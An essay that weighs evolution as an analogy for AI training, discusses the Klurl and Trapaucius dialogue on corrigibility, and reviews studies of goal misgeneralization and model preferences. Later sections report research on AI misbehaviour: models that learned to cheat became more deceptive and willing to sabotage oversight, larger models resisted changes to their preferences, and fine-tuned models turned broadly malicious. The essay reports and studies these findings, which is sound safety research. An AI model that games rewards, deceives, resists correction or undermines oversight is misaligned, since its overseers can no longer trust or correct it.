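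Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism played a real part in ending slavery. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that it spread partly because it gave Christians a reason to convert foreigners. They add that nobody has really tested whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a religion that people deeply believe in.

There is a good case that Christianity helped end slavery. Quakers and evangelical Christians led the British campaign against the slave trade and said their faith was the reason. But Christians had lived with slavery for some 1,700 years by then, and slaveholders quoted the Bible too. Revolutionary France, which was hostile to the Church, abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after enslaved people in what is now Haiti had risen up and largely freed themselves. The historian Eric Williams argued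 in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies became less valuable, but Seymour Drescher later answered that the trade was still profitable when Britain banned it in 1807.

Religion therefore seems to have strongly influenced who campaigned for abolition and how, but it was hardly enough by itself to bring abolition about. It is much harder to say whether abolition would have happened without religion, because there is only one history to examine.

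More recently, people have begun choosing to have small families. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now, and many couples who could afford to raise six stop at one or two. They have better contraception, their children rarely die, and schooling is expensive. This choice is striking to a biologist because it probably lowers a couple's inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well their genes spread, counting the copies their relatives carry.

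Smaller families don't have to mean that parents' final values changed. People may always have wanted sex, comfort, status and children who do well, and hardly anyone has ever wanted to spread their genes as such. The same wants that once led to large families now lead to small ones because circumstances have changed.

### Genes, culture and reflection

Three processes can change values, at different speeds. Genetic evolution changes the dispositions people are born with by favoring those that help their carriers leave descendants. It can be quick when selection is as severe as it was for Belyaev's foxes, but no human population has faced selection nearly that severe in the eight generations since Britain abolished slavery.

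Cultural transmission changes what people learn from parents, teachers, priests and friends, and it can spread ideas that do nothing for their carriers' genes. Celibate monks, for example, have passed on their way of life for well over a thousand years. Culture can also influence genetic evolution, as when genes that let adults digest milk became common in populations that kept cattle. But Wrangham knows of no case in which competition between groups with different cultures has led to a genetic change.

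Individual reflection can change a person's values within one lifetime. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a Cambridge student, won a Latin essay competition on whether it was right to enslave people against their will. He had entered for the prize, but on the ride to London afterwards he couldn't stop thinking about what he had read. He got off his horse near the village of Wadesmill and concluded that if the essay was true, somebody ought to end the slave trade. He spent much of the rest of his life working to end it.

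Clarkson's change of heart depended on all three processes. He could feel for people in pain because humans had evolved that capacity. His Christian upbringing gave him moral ideas to reason from, and his university set the question. Thousands of people with the same nature and much the same education did not reach his conclusion, so his own reasoning also mattered. But it made a difference only because he and others then persuaded the public.

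### What became of the other human species

At least four human species were alive a hundred thousand years ago, but only one is alive today. What happened to the others is some evidence of whether a successor lets creatures that resemble it survive.

The last Homo erectus on Java apparently died out as jungle replaced the open country they lived in. Our species probably did not cause this. According to *Disentangling isolated dental remains of Asian Pleistocene hominins and pongines*, Homo sapiens crossed the islands of Southeast Asia 63,000 to 73,000 years ago, at least 35,000 years after the last known Homo erectus fossils. But the latest known fossil is unlikely to be from the last individual, so the two species may have met.

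Two small species probably related to Homo erectus lasted longer. Homo floresiensis survived on the island of Flores until 50,000 or 60,000 years ago, and the known remains of Homo luzonensis in the Philippines are about 67,000 years old. Both seem to have vanished around the time our species arrived in the region. The timing suggests that our species may have played a part, but nobody has found direct evidence of what happened to them.

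Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and within roughly 2,000 years the tools of Homo sapiens had replaced theirs across Europe. Researchers have proposed several causes, including violence, diseases to which Neanderthals had no immunity, competition for food, changes in climate and inbreeding. Several of these probably acted together on a population that was already small. Interbreeding with Homo sapiens also played a part, and most people outside Africa now get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Some people in Asia and the Pacific also carry DNA from the Denisovans, another extinct group.

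Neanderthals were very much like us. They made sophisticated tools, and some of them lived for years with severe injuries, which suggests that others looked after them. They still died out, though it is unclear how much the attitudes of Homo sapiens had to do with it. If disease killed most of them, even kind neighbours could have done little to help. Our ancestors could also have caused them to starve by taking the best hunting grounds, without hating them.

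Our closest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos. Both species are endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests, but other people work hard to save them. Sting spent his last years in a reserve for bonobos.

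## What the change in human values lets one predict about AI

Natural selection pushed humans only towards inclusive genetic fitness, which means spreading copies of their genes. Yet hardly anyone wants fitness itself, and people take the contraceptive pill. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this precedent. Developers push an AI towards a high score in a similar way, so they shouldn't count on getting an AI that wants a high score or whatever they hoped the score would measure.

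Humans are strong evidence that selecting hard for something need not produce a mind that wants it. But they are a single case, so we can't infer from them how often training would produce an AI that wants something other than what it was selected for, or whether that would be bad for us. That depends on how closely training resembles evolution.

### Matching the parts

| In evolution | Nearest thing in AI training | How they differ |
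|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Selection can't look ahead. Developers can test a model, change the training and start again. |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The reward | Nobody calculates an animal's fitness. A program or a grader works out the reward, and developers can rewrite the rules. |
| The genome | The model's weights, or the code that trains it | Genes don't store what a person learns in life. The weights store what the model learns in training. |
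| The world our ancestors lived in | The training data and tasks | Developers choose the data and tasks. |
| Supermarkets and contraception | Options an AI gets only after training | The match is fairly close. |

The table leaves out a difference that favours the optimists. The biologist W. D. Hamilton developed the idea of inclusive fitness in 1964, so for nearly all of history nobody could have wanted it. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are in pre-training, before anyone rewards it for either. But biologists who understand Hamilton's idea don't donate sperm as often as they can, so learning what selection favoured seems to have little effect on people whose wants have already formed. If it matters whether the concept is learned before wants form, language models are in a better position than we were.

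Another difference favours the pessimists, because AI training can go wrong at two points and evolution could at only one. The reward may fail to capture what developers intend, and the model may then learn to want something other than what the reward favours. Evolution had no intentions, so the only gap is between what it selected for and what people want.

Humans have also been very successful at spreading their genes. Probably well under a million people were alive 100,000 years ago, and there are now more than eight billion. One optimist argues that if developers align AI with us as well as evolution aligned us with the spread of human DNA, humanity wins in a fairly strong sense. That is a reasonable description of the result so far, but most of the growth happened while people had no good contraception. It is too early to say how well people's desires will lead them to spread their genes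 once they can have almost anything they like.

### Klurl and Trapaucius

Yudkowsky's *On Fleshling Safety* (2025) is a dialogue between two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius. Trapaucius started life on Earth with a simple chemical that copied itself. On his last visit, 20,000 years before the story, he saw people hunting with bows and arrows. Unlike the early hominids in the book's ice cream example, these people belonged to our species and had nearly the same genes as we do. He could therefore have studied the instincts the machines argue about, but it never occurred to him.

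He now expects humans to let him rewrite their goals and to hand over their precious metals. The share he asks for rises during the argument from half to more than nine-tenths. Every machine parent in his world builds its children to accept correction, a trait the machines call korrigibility, and he assumes humans have it too. He thinks this is the simplest way for a mind to work, because a mind that adopts its maker's purposes has only one set of purposes to track. It would also be useful, since a child who ignores its parents may walk off a cliff. He has seen human children obey their parents, and when they disobey, he assumes they have made an error, since humans can't reliably multiply large numbers either.

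Klurl replies that a thousand other ways of thinking would also make children listen to their parents some of the time. For example, the children might have a mixture of love, imitation and respect. In a family of hunters, this mixture would look much like korrigibility, but it would look very different if a stranger arrived in a spaceship, announced that he had created life on Earth and asked for everyone's iridium.

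Trapaucius answers that his theory is simpler. Klurl objects that korrigibility seems simple to machines only because they have a short word for it and a lot of code to make it work. "It is bits that we ought to count, not words," he says. Korrigibility may be no simpler than its rivals when measured in bits. The same problem affects any simplicity prior that depends on somebody's choice of language.

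Klurl also warns against starting with the solution you would like and then looking for reasons evolution would find it. He asks how evolution would stop foxes from eating all the rabbits and then starving. Trapaucius suggests foxes would learn to restrain themselves, because groups of greedy foxes would die out. Klurl says researchers tested the idea by selecting whole populations for slow growth, and some of the animals ate each other's young. The biologist Michael Wade got a similar result with flour beetles in the 1970s.

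Trapaucius complains that Klurl treats evolution as if it picked minds at random. Klurl denies this. He agrees that selection favours some minds over others, and asks whether it favours korrigibility strongly enough. If korrigibility is r times as likely as each of n equally likely rivals, its probability is

r ÷ (r + n)

If korrigibility is 10 times as likely as each of 1,000 rivals (r = 10, n = 1,000), its probability is about 1%, even though it is the single most likely outcome. With only ten rivals, its probability rises to 50%. If selection favoured it by a trillion to one over each of those ten, it would be practically certain.

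This is the best part of the dialogue, because it shows what the two sides would have to estimate. It also shows that Klurl has established little beyond good reason to think Trapaucius is overconfident. He doesn't know r or n for humans, and the dialogue doesn't give them for AI.

When the machines arrive, they find thousands of nuclear weapons, which Trapaucius had said humans could not build. They also find religion. Trapaucius is delighted to read how eagerly people promise to obey their creator, but Klurl doubts that they would recognise him as the creator they meant. To settle the matter, they seize a woman named Karissa Sivar and try to build a lie detector by ordering her to answer some sums correctly and others incorrectly. She makes a show of tensing whenever she answers incorrectly, so that the machines will learn to look for the wrong signs.

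They leave without an answer. Humans then race to build a superintelligence, but before they finish, a device that Trapaucius had unknowingly buried in a mountain destroys the Earth. Nobody in the story finds out whether humanity would have obeyed, so readers answer that question from what they know about people.

### An author who knew the ending

Several readers thought this made the debate unfair. Klurl suggests that humans might build nuclear weapons and feel love and respect, and he turns out to be right because Yudkowsky took these examples from real life. One reader wrote a parody in which two characters discuss which number a random device will produce. One worries that it will be 8,888,888,888 and dismisses the other's silly reasons for doubting it. The device then produces that number.

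Another reader defended Klurl by arguing that he never claims to know what humans will be like. He names possibilities and says Trapaucius shouldn't rule them out. Yudkowsky used real human traits as the examples because readers can see at once that they are possible.

The defence is right about the logic, but the critics are right that the story leaves readers feeling that confident guesses about minds usually fail. One invented case can't show how often they do. The opposite story would be easy to write. In it, Trapaucius sees mothers nursing their babies and predicts that mothers will still love their babies in 20,000 years. Klurl objects that a thousand other instincts could produce nursing. When they return to Earth, they find that Trapaucius was right.

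Klurl's guesses are also rather close to korrigibility, since love, imitation and respect all lead people to defer to others to some extent. One reader thought that if an alien proved he had created us, people would give him some iridium and a few would volunteer to take on new values. Trapaucius would get some of what he wanted, though less than he hoped for.

A more important objection is that Trapaucius did nothing to make humans obedient. As one reader points out, people who think Anthropic's Claude is fairly corrigible base this on its training, not on a belief that every mind naturally defers to its maker. They believe that Claude already had the idea of following instructions from its data, that Anthropic trained it to follow them, and that this training carries over to new situations well enough to be useful. The reader compares their belief to Newton's theory of gravity, which is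 slightly wrong but good enough to land people on the moon. Soares uses the same theory to make the opposite point, because it fails at very high energies. Both are right about Newton, but the comparison doesn't show which case a superintelligence would resemble.

Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he was writing for people who think that training an AI towards some motive gives it a reason to have that motive. The dialogue is a good answer to them, but a weaker one to people who have evidence about what a particular kind of training does.

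### Bear fat with honey

Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the same reasoning to food. Aliens who understood evolution could work out that humans would crave sugar, fat and salt. They might then predict that people with advanced technology would eat raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but they wouldn't predict ice cream.

Yudkowsky used to say that ice cream combined sweetness, fat and salt in a way that nothing in our ancestors' world could match. Someone pointed out that our ancestors had honey, animal fat and salt, and he turned that objection into his bear fat example.

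In 2025, a blogger served rendered bear fat with honey, flaky salt, bread and crackers at a writers' residency to find out what it tasted like. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey that asked them to rate the bear fat and ice cream out of 10.

| Taster | Bear fat | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |

Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one had no preference. Both foods averaged 8.5.

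Five people with a preference would be a tiny sample even if picked at random. If four in five people in the world preferred ice cream, a random group of five would still include two or more who preferred bear fat about a quarter of the time. But these five were people who were willing to try bear fat and stayed to fill in a form about it. They were also comparing a novelty with their memory of ice cream, and the blogger had bought fancy honey and salt. The tasting shows that the dish is edible and that some people like it a lot, but not how popular it would be.

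Yudkowsky replied that if bear fat were that good, supermarkets would sell it. He suspected that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong. Others pointed out that bears are very hard to farm, so supermarkets wouldn't sell the dish however good it was.

The book's argument is about what an agent will choose once it can get whatever it wants. If people preferred bear fat and ate ice cream only because cows are easier to keep, the example would be weaker, since greater power would bring people closer to the aliens' prediction. This is probably not the case, but nobody knew that when the book came out, because hardly anyone had tried the dish.

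Another reader thought ice cream was easier to predict than the book suggests, because people were always going to get their fat from domesticated herbivores and their sugar from crops, and cream is much easier to digest in large amounts than pure fat. Others answered that this is easy to say in hindsight. The reader partly agreed, but argued that nobody has to predict ice cream a million years ahead, because someone who keeps watching can correct their forecast when people domesticate cattle, thousands of years before the first ice cream.

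The aliens' forecast was also fairly good. They expected people to love something sweet and fatty with a little salt, and people do. Ice cream is an unexpected food, but it still provides the sugar and fat our ancestors needed. The sucralose in the story of Mink supports Yudkowsky and Soares better, because it satisfies a craving without providing what the craving was for.

### A designer who goes away

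Critics often object that developers, unlike evolution, have intentions and pay close attention. Steven Byrnes changed the story to address the point about intentions. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his version, which replaces evolution with Ev, an intelligent designer who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years.

Suppose Ev, an intelligent planner, wanted people to have as many descendants as possible, and so made them enjoy sex and love children. It later returns to find them using condoms and treating small dogs as if they were children. Ev chose people's drives with some care, but it wasn't there when they invented things it hadn't thought of.

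An optimist can reply that Ev would have got a lot right. It could have looked at the drives it was leaving people with and predicted that they would still feel empathy for their friends, look after their children and want revenge on their enemies, as they did 100,000 years ago. Byrnes grants this but thinks human life has changed enormously, and that modern people do and want things that Ev would never have expected.

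A commenter replied that people still avoid pain and injury, even though many of the dangers, such as car accidents, are new. By the same reasoning, the commenter expects a well-trained AI to do some wild and surprising things as it grows more capable, but not to wipe people out for their atoms, because training would give very high priority to not killing humans.

The example of pain depends on a lasting signal, which an AI may not have. People still feel the pain that taught their ancestors to avoid injury. A broken leg hurts whether a mammoth or a car breaks it, so each new generation learns to be careful around new dangers. Once developers stop training a model, however, it no longer receives the reward that taught it to treat people well, and it has to rely on what it has already learned. An AI that kept learning after its release would need a signal that still worked in situations its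 developers had never imagined.

The story's lesson is mostly about the designer's absence. A developer who checks on an AI every week is in a much better position than Ev, but can still miss a great deal in a short time if there are many copies of the AI. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in the AI 2027 scenario would do 100,000 years of work in six months, even at human speed. It matters a lot whether people look at what the copies are learning during that time, and whether they can still change it.

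### Evolution or upbringing

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that people who use the analogy between evolution and AI training have matched up the wrong parts. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outpace whatever was keeping it safe, as human abilities outpaced evolution.

Evolution shaped human behaviour indirectly, through genes that set up how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person's experiences then shaped their behaviour. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour. On Pope's view, training an AI is therefore more like one person's upbringing than like evolution, and the developers' reward corresponds to the brain's reward system rather than to genetic fitness.

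This changes what the ice cream example means. A hunter 100,000 years ago had never tasted ice cream, so he didn't want it. A child today tastes it, enjoys it and wants more. For Pope, the hunter and the child are like two training runs on different data, so it is a mistake to treat modern people as a model that was trained in the Stone Age and then used in the modern world. The child came to want ice cream because the child's brain rewarded eating it, as one would expect from training.

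I think Pope is right that learners come to want what their training rewards. But developers have to choose the reward, as Ev did. If Ev wanted children to eat well and gave them a reward system that responds to sugar, they could learn exactly what the system taught and still eat badly. Pope's correction moves much of the problem from how the AI learns to how developers choose what to reward. The problem does then look easier to solve, because developers can change a reward as soon as they see what it is teaching, while Ev had to wait 100,000 years.

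Pope also attributes the rapid growth of human abilities to culture. In most species, the members of each generation collectively go through billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction change the next generation's inherited traits only slightly. Once our ancestors could teach what they had learned, they could suddenly pass on an enormous amount of learning that would previously have been lost. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* compares current AI training to a single continuous lifetime, because developers don't wipe a model's weights every generation. If this comparison holds, AI can't make a similar jump by starting to retain learning that it now loses.

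Pope argues that developers would have to do three things to repeat the human pattern. They would have to build a learner inside their AI whose goals did not include human values, let it do billions of times as much learning as the outer training process, and then not intervene.

One critic thinks Pope has the history wrong. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. If keeping what earlier generations learned is so useful, it would be surprising if such a big gain had gone unused until humans evolved. This is a fair objection to the size of the jump in Pope's account, though animals pass on far less knowledge in these ways than humans do through culture.

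Others think AI development has moved towards the pattern Pope describes. Models now work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, and AIs increasingly help with AI research, which looks a bit like humans teaching humans. The resemblance is still partial, because developers reward the results of the reasoning and so have much more influence over it than evolution had over human conversations. It would be closer if AIs kept what they learned from one task to the next, or trained their own successors, without people checking what they passed on.

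Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about a sharp left turn. A critic replied that this standard would rule out most comparisons, because every case has its own particular causes once you understand it well enough. Pope's argument is a good reason not to predict how fast AI will advance from the human example, but it doesn't refute the simpler point that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another.

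### What an early observer could have predicted

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares point to ice cream, which nobody could have foreseen, while almost anyone could have predicted the optimists' example of parental love. An intelligent observer who studied people closely 100,000 years ago, with no idea what they would invent, could have made forecasts at several levels of detail.

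| Level of detail | A forecast it might have made | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Broad drives | People will avoid pain, love their children, seek status and take revenge. | Right |
| What satisfies a drive | People will enjoy food that is sweet, fatty and salty. | Right, but some of the sweetness now comes without energy |
| Particular things | People will feast on bear fat and honey. | Wrong |
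| How drives trade off | People who love children and have plenty of food will have many. | Wrong in most rich countries |
| Who counts | People will care about their relatives and allies. | Right, but some also came to care about strangers and animals |
| What selection favoured | People will try to leave as many descendants as possible. | Wrong |

An observer of early Homo erectus could probably have made most of the forecasts in the first row too, since fear of pain, care for the young and concern with status seem to be older than our genus. The observer would have found it harder to predict how far people would go in caring for anyone outside the family.

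We can know whether an AI would leave room for people without a forecast as detailed as predicting ice cream. Klurl himself makes this point when he says that customers for his space stations can't predict where he will put the pipes, but can predict that the station won't throw them into the sun. Similarly, nobody would need to guess what a superintelligence would do with the moons of Jupiter, as long as people could be sure that it would want humans to live well.

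But a forecast as broad as "it will care about people in some way" isn't enough. We would also need to know that the AI cared about actual people, not just about signs of approval that it could get more easily from something else, and that it would go on caring when it could get much more of something else it wanted. Those questions belong to the rows about what satisfies a drive, how drives trade off and who counts, where the observer's record is mixed. Pessimists have to answer them too. They don't have to say what an AI will want in place of people, but they do have to explain why its concern for people would fail on these points.

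Parental love is the most encouraging case. Most parents want their own child to do well, and wouldn't exchange her for a more affectionate robot. Contraception is consistent with this, because loving the children you have doesn't commit you to having more. An AI that felt this way about humans might not create as many of us as it could, but it would look after the people who already existed. But in many societies, parents who couldn't feed another baby left it to die.

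The sweet tooth is the discouraging case, because a sweetener with no food value can satisfy it. Evolution produced both drives in the same species, so we can't use its similarity to training to predict which of them an AI's concern for people would be like.

People may accept sucralose more readily than a substitute for their own child because sucralose is new, whereas substitutes for an animal's own young have existed for a very long time, and animals that accept them leave fewer offspring. Reed warblers, for example, will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size after it has pushed their eggs out of the nest. Birds that have lived alongside cuckoos for many generations often become better at spotting a strange egg and throwing it out. Developers could try to give an AI a similar ability by training it on cases where what pleases people differs from what helps them, as long as the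 graders can tell the difference. But they can do this only for the substitutes they think of, and a superintelligence might invent others.

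## What the values of trained models show so far

Researchers can test today's AIs by inventing a substitute for whatever an AI has learned to pursue, offering it and seeing what the AI pursues.

### The runner that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

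When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the network got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies in the player's path, and the small difference could come from the trained network being better at staying alive.

The network didn't have a single wrong goal either. One part chose moves, and another estimated how well the game was going. The second part gave its highest estimates next to the wall, where the coin used to be. But when Langosco and colleagues let the player pass through the wall, the first part kept moving it right all 114 times it got there. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions beavers that plug holes wherever they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. The network similarly responded to something that used to go with the coin.

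Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) got a similar result by spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, after which the network could find them anywhere. A network that looked for cheese in a maze was harder to correct, and kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the researchers had varied that location over quite a large area.

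In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

These results don't show how often goal misgeneralization happens, because the researchers designed the levels so that two goals would coincide. They also knew which feature to vary, and the developers of a larger model may not know this.

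### What models choose when they have to choose

Language models can answer questions about what they want, so researchers can ask them about hundreds of outcomes. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked each model which outcome it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

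They then looked for scores, called utilities, that would explain a model's choices. Each outcome x has an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is a standard function that turns the result into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If x's average is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, it is about 84%. When one set of scores predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent in the sense that they fit a single ranking.

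Larger models were more coherent. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. They also used their rankings when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

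The most striking results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Since ln 1 is 0, one life from the first country has utility b₁. If a is the same for both countries, that life is worth e^((b₁ − b₂) ÷ a) lives from the second. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, although the researchers stress that this doesn't mean present models actively resist them. More reassuringly, larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that gave them coercive power.

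The main criticism is that the models weren't allowed to answer that they had no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how researchers ask.

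Tie-breaking alone probably doesn't explain the ten-to-one figure. If GPT-4o valued everyone equally and the forced choice only showed how it breaks ties, it should still clearly prefer saving ten Americans to saving one Japanese person. But the figure comes from fitted curves, which may exaggerate a slight preference. Choosing "no preference" every time isn't strong evidence of impartiality either, because any developer would want a model to give that answer. Neither question format tests what GPT-4o would do if it were dispatching ambulances.

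*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. It measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tests, its correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" about the abstract values, the correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because this filtered out its weak preferences. But when models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation for their remaining choices fell to around zero or below.

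The same researchers also put each model's own ranking into its instructions, which should have made the ranking easier to act on. This often made the match worse, and consistently did so for Anthropic's Claude models.

Some preferences are much less sensitive to wording. *EconEvals* (2025) tested how patient six models were about money, using 36 versions of a question that differed only in the names of the people involved. Differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variation in answers, and the version had no significant effect. Khan and colleagues made slightly bigger changes, such as reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words, and these often shifted the answers by more than countries typically differ. So models seem to have some lasting preferences, but a ranking obtained from one kind of question is poor evidence of what a model would give up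 to satisfy them.

### Values in ordinary use

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude behaved in ordinary use. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, kept the 308,210 that called for some judgment, and had another copy of Claude label the values in its answers. For example, if a user complained about their job and Claude suggested learning new skills, the label might be "professional growth".

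The labels covered 3,307 values, but a few were far more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Claude supported users' values much more often than it resisted them. It resisted strongly in 3% of cases, typically when users wanted something harmful, and in those cases it more openly stated values such as preventing harm. Labels like "dominance" and "amorality" were very rare, and the researchers suspected that many of these cases were jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its training.

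People who expect training to work would hope for this result, but it's mostly evidence about how Claude behaves as an assistant, since the job requires helpfulness and professionalism. In about a fifth of the supportive conversations, Claude also expressed the same value as the user, which could be sensitivity to what the user cares about or mild flattery. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to judge Claude, and they acknowledge that it may be biased toward finding helpfulness. They also say that nobody can fully determine a model's underlying values from its conversations.

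### How insecure code changed answers about everything else

A little training on one task can sometimes change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, which suggests that its earlier good behaviour did not reflect firmly held values. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. The apparent purpose of the code therefore mattered as well as its contents.

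*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model did 23.1 percentage points worse than the original on a test of deception, 19.5 points worse on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 13.4 points worse on a set of alignment questions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the result to models fine-tuned on bad advice about health, law, money and cars. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning could produce the same effect, even though a reward gives a model much less information than a written answer. The researchers took this to mean that models learn broad malice easily, perhaps because they already have some representation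 of it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single one produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text that most activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

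On this account, pre-training teaches a model about bad characters, and fine-tuning on harmful answers makes it more likely to play one. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions evidence that a model learns to be bad in general more easily than it learns to be bad in only one way. The account would also explain why fine-tuning on insecure code written for a class doesn't have this effect, since a good teacher might write that code too.

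Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each of 822 questions was to the fine-tuning data. The more similar a question was, the more malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The correlation between a question's distance from the data and the malice of the answer averaged −0.73. Presenting the same content in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect. A model told to act evil behaved badly whether or not the question resembled the fine-tuning data.

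This is a good argument against the claim that the model has become an evil character. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that fine-tuning strengthens villainous features, more in some contexts than in others. Directly changing those features changes the behaviour, so they are probably part of the cause. But if values are what a system pursues across many different situations, malice that fades as the questions get less familiar is a rather poor example of a value. The malice scores are also rough, because a language model assigned them and their correlation with human ratings was only about 0.6.

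### How widespread and lasting the effect is

GPT-4o may not be typical. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and none in six. Both are very large, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability protects a model's values. The paper also suggests that models that behaved better to begin with had more to lose, and that fine-tuning wears away their earlier training. But Wang and colleagues got the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so losing refusal training can't be the whole explanation.

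Some of the measured effect may also come from general damage to the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that all eight models it tested became less coherent after harmful fine-tuning, and two lost more than five percentage points on capability tests. The models already had deception rates between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, so researchers who tested only the fine-tuned versions could easily attribute too much deception to the fine-tuning.

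A milder test of the newest models puts harmful examples in the prompt without training the models further. In a small comparison in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 40.6% of unrelated questions after seeing bad financial advice presented as example answers. When the advice came in documents, the rate was zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers after seeing examples of false beliefs. But each rate is based on only about 30 answers, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

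The damage seems easy to repair. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples were enough, but later traced most of this effect to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could still make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. These results are evidence against expecting either good or bad values to last once a model has acquired them.

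Developers don't normally train models on thousands of insecure programs, and critics say such narrow data is a poor stand-in for real training. But cheating for reward is a realistic problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that learning to cheat on tasks also made a model more broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not generally malicious.

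MacDiarmid's team prevented the broader misalignment by giving the model documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. So the effect of a reward on a model's broader behavior appears to depend partly on how the text it has already been given describes the kind of person who would earn that reward.

### Whether stories about AI come true

Training text also includes what people write about AIs, much of which is alarming. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects models' behavior by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly made the models behave worse, while adding documents about AIs behaving well cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

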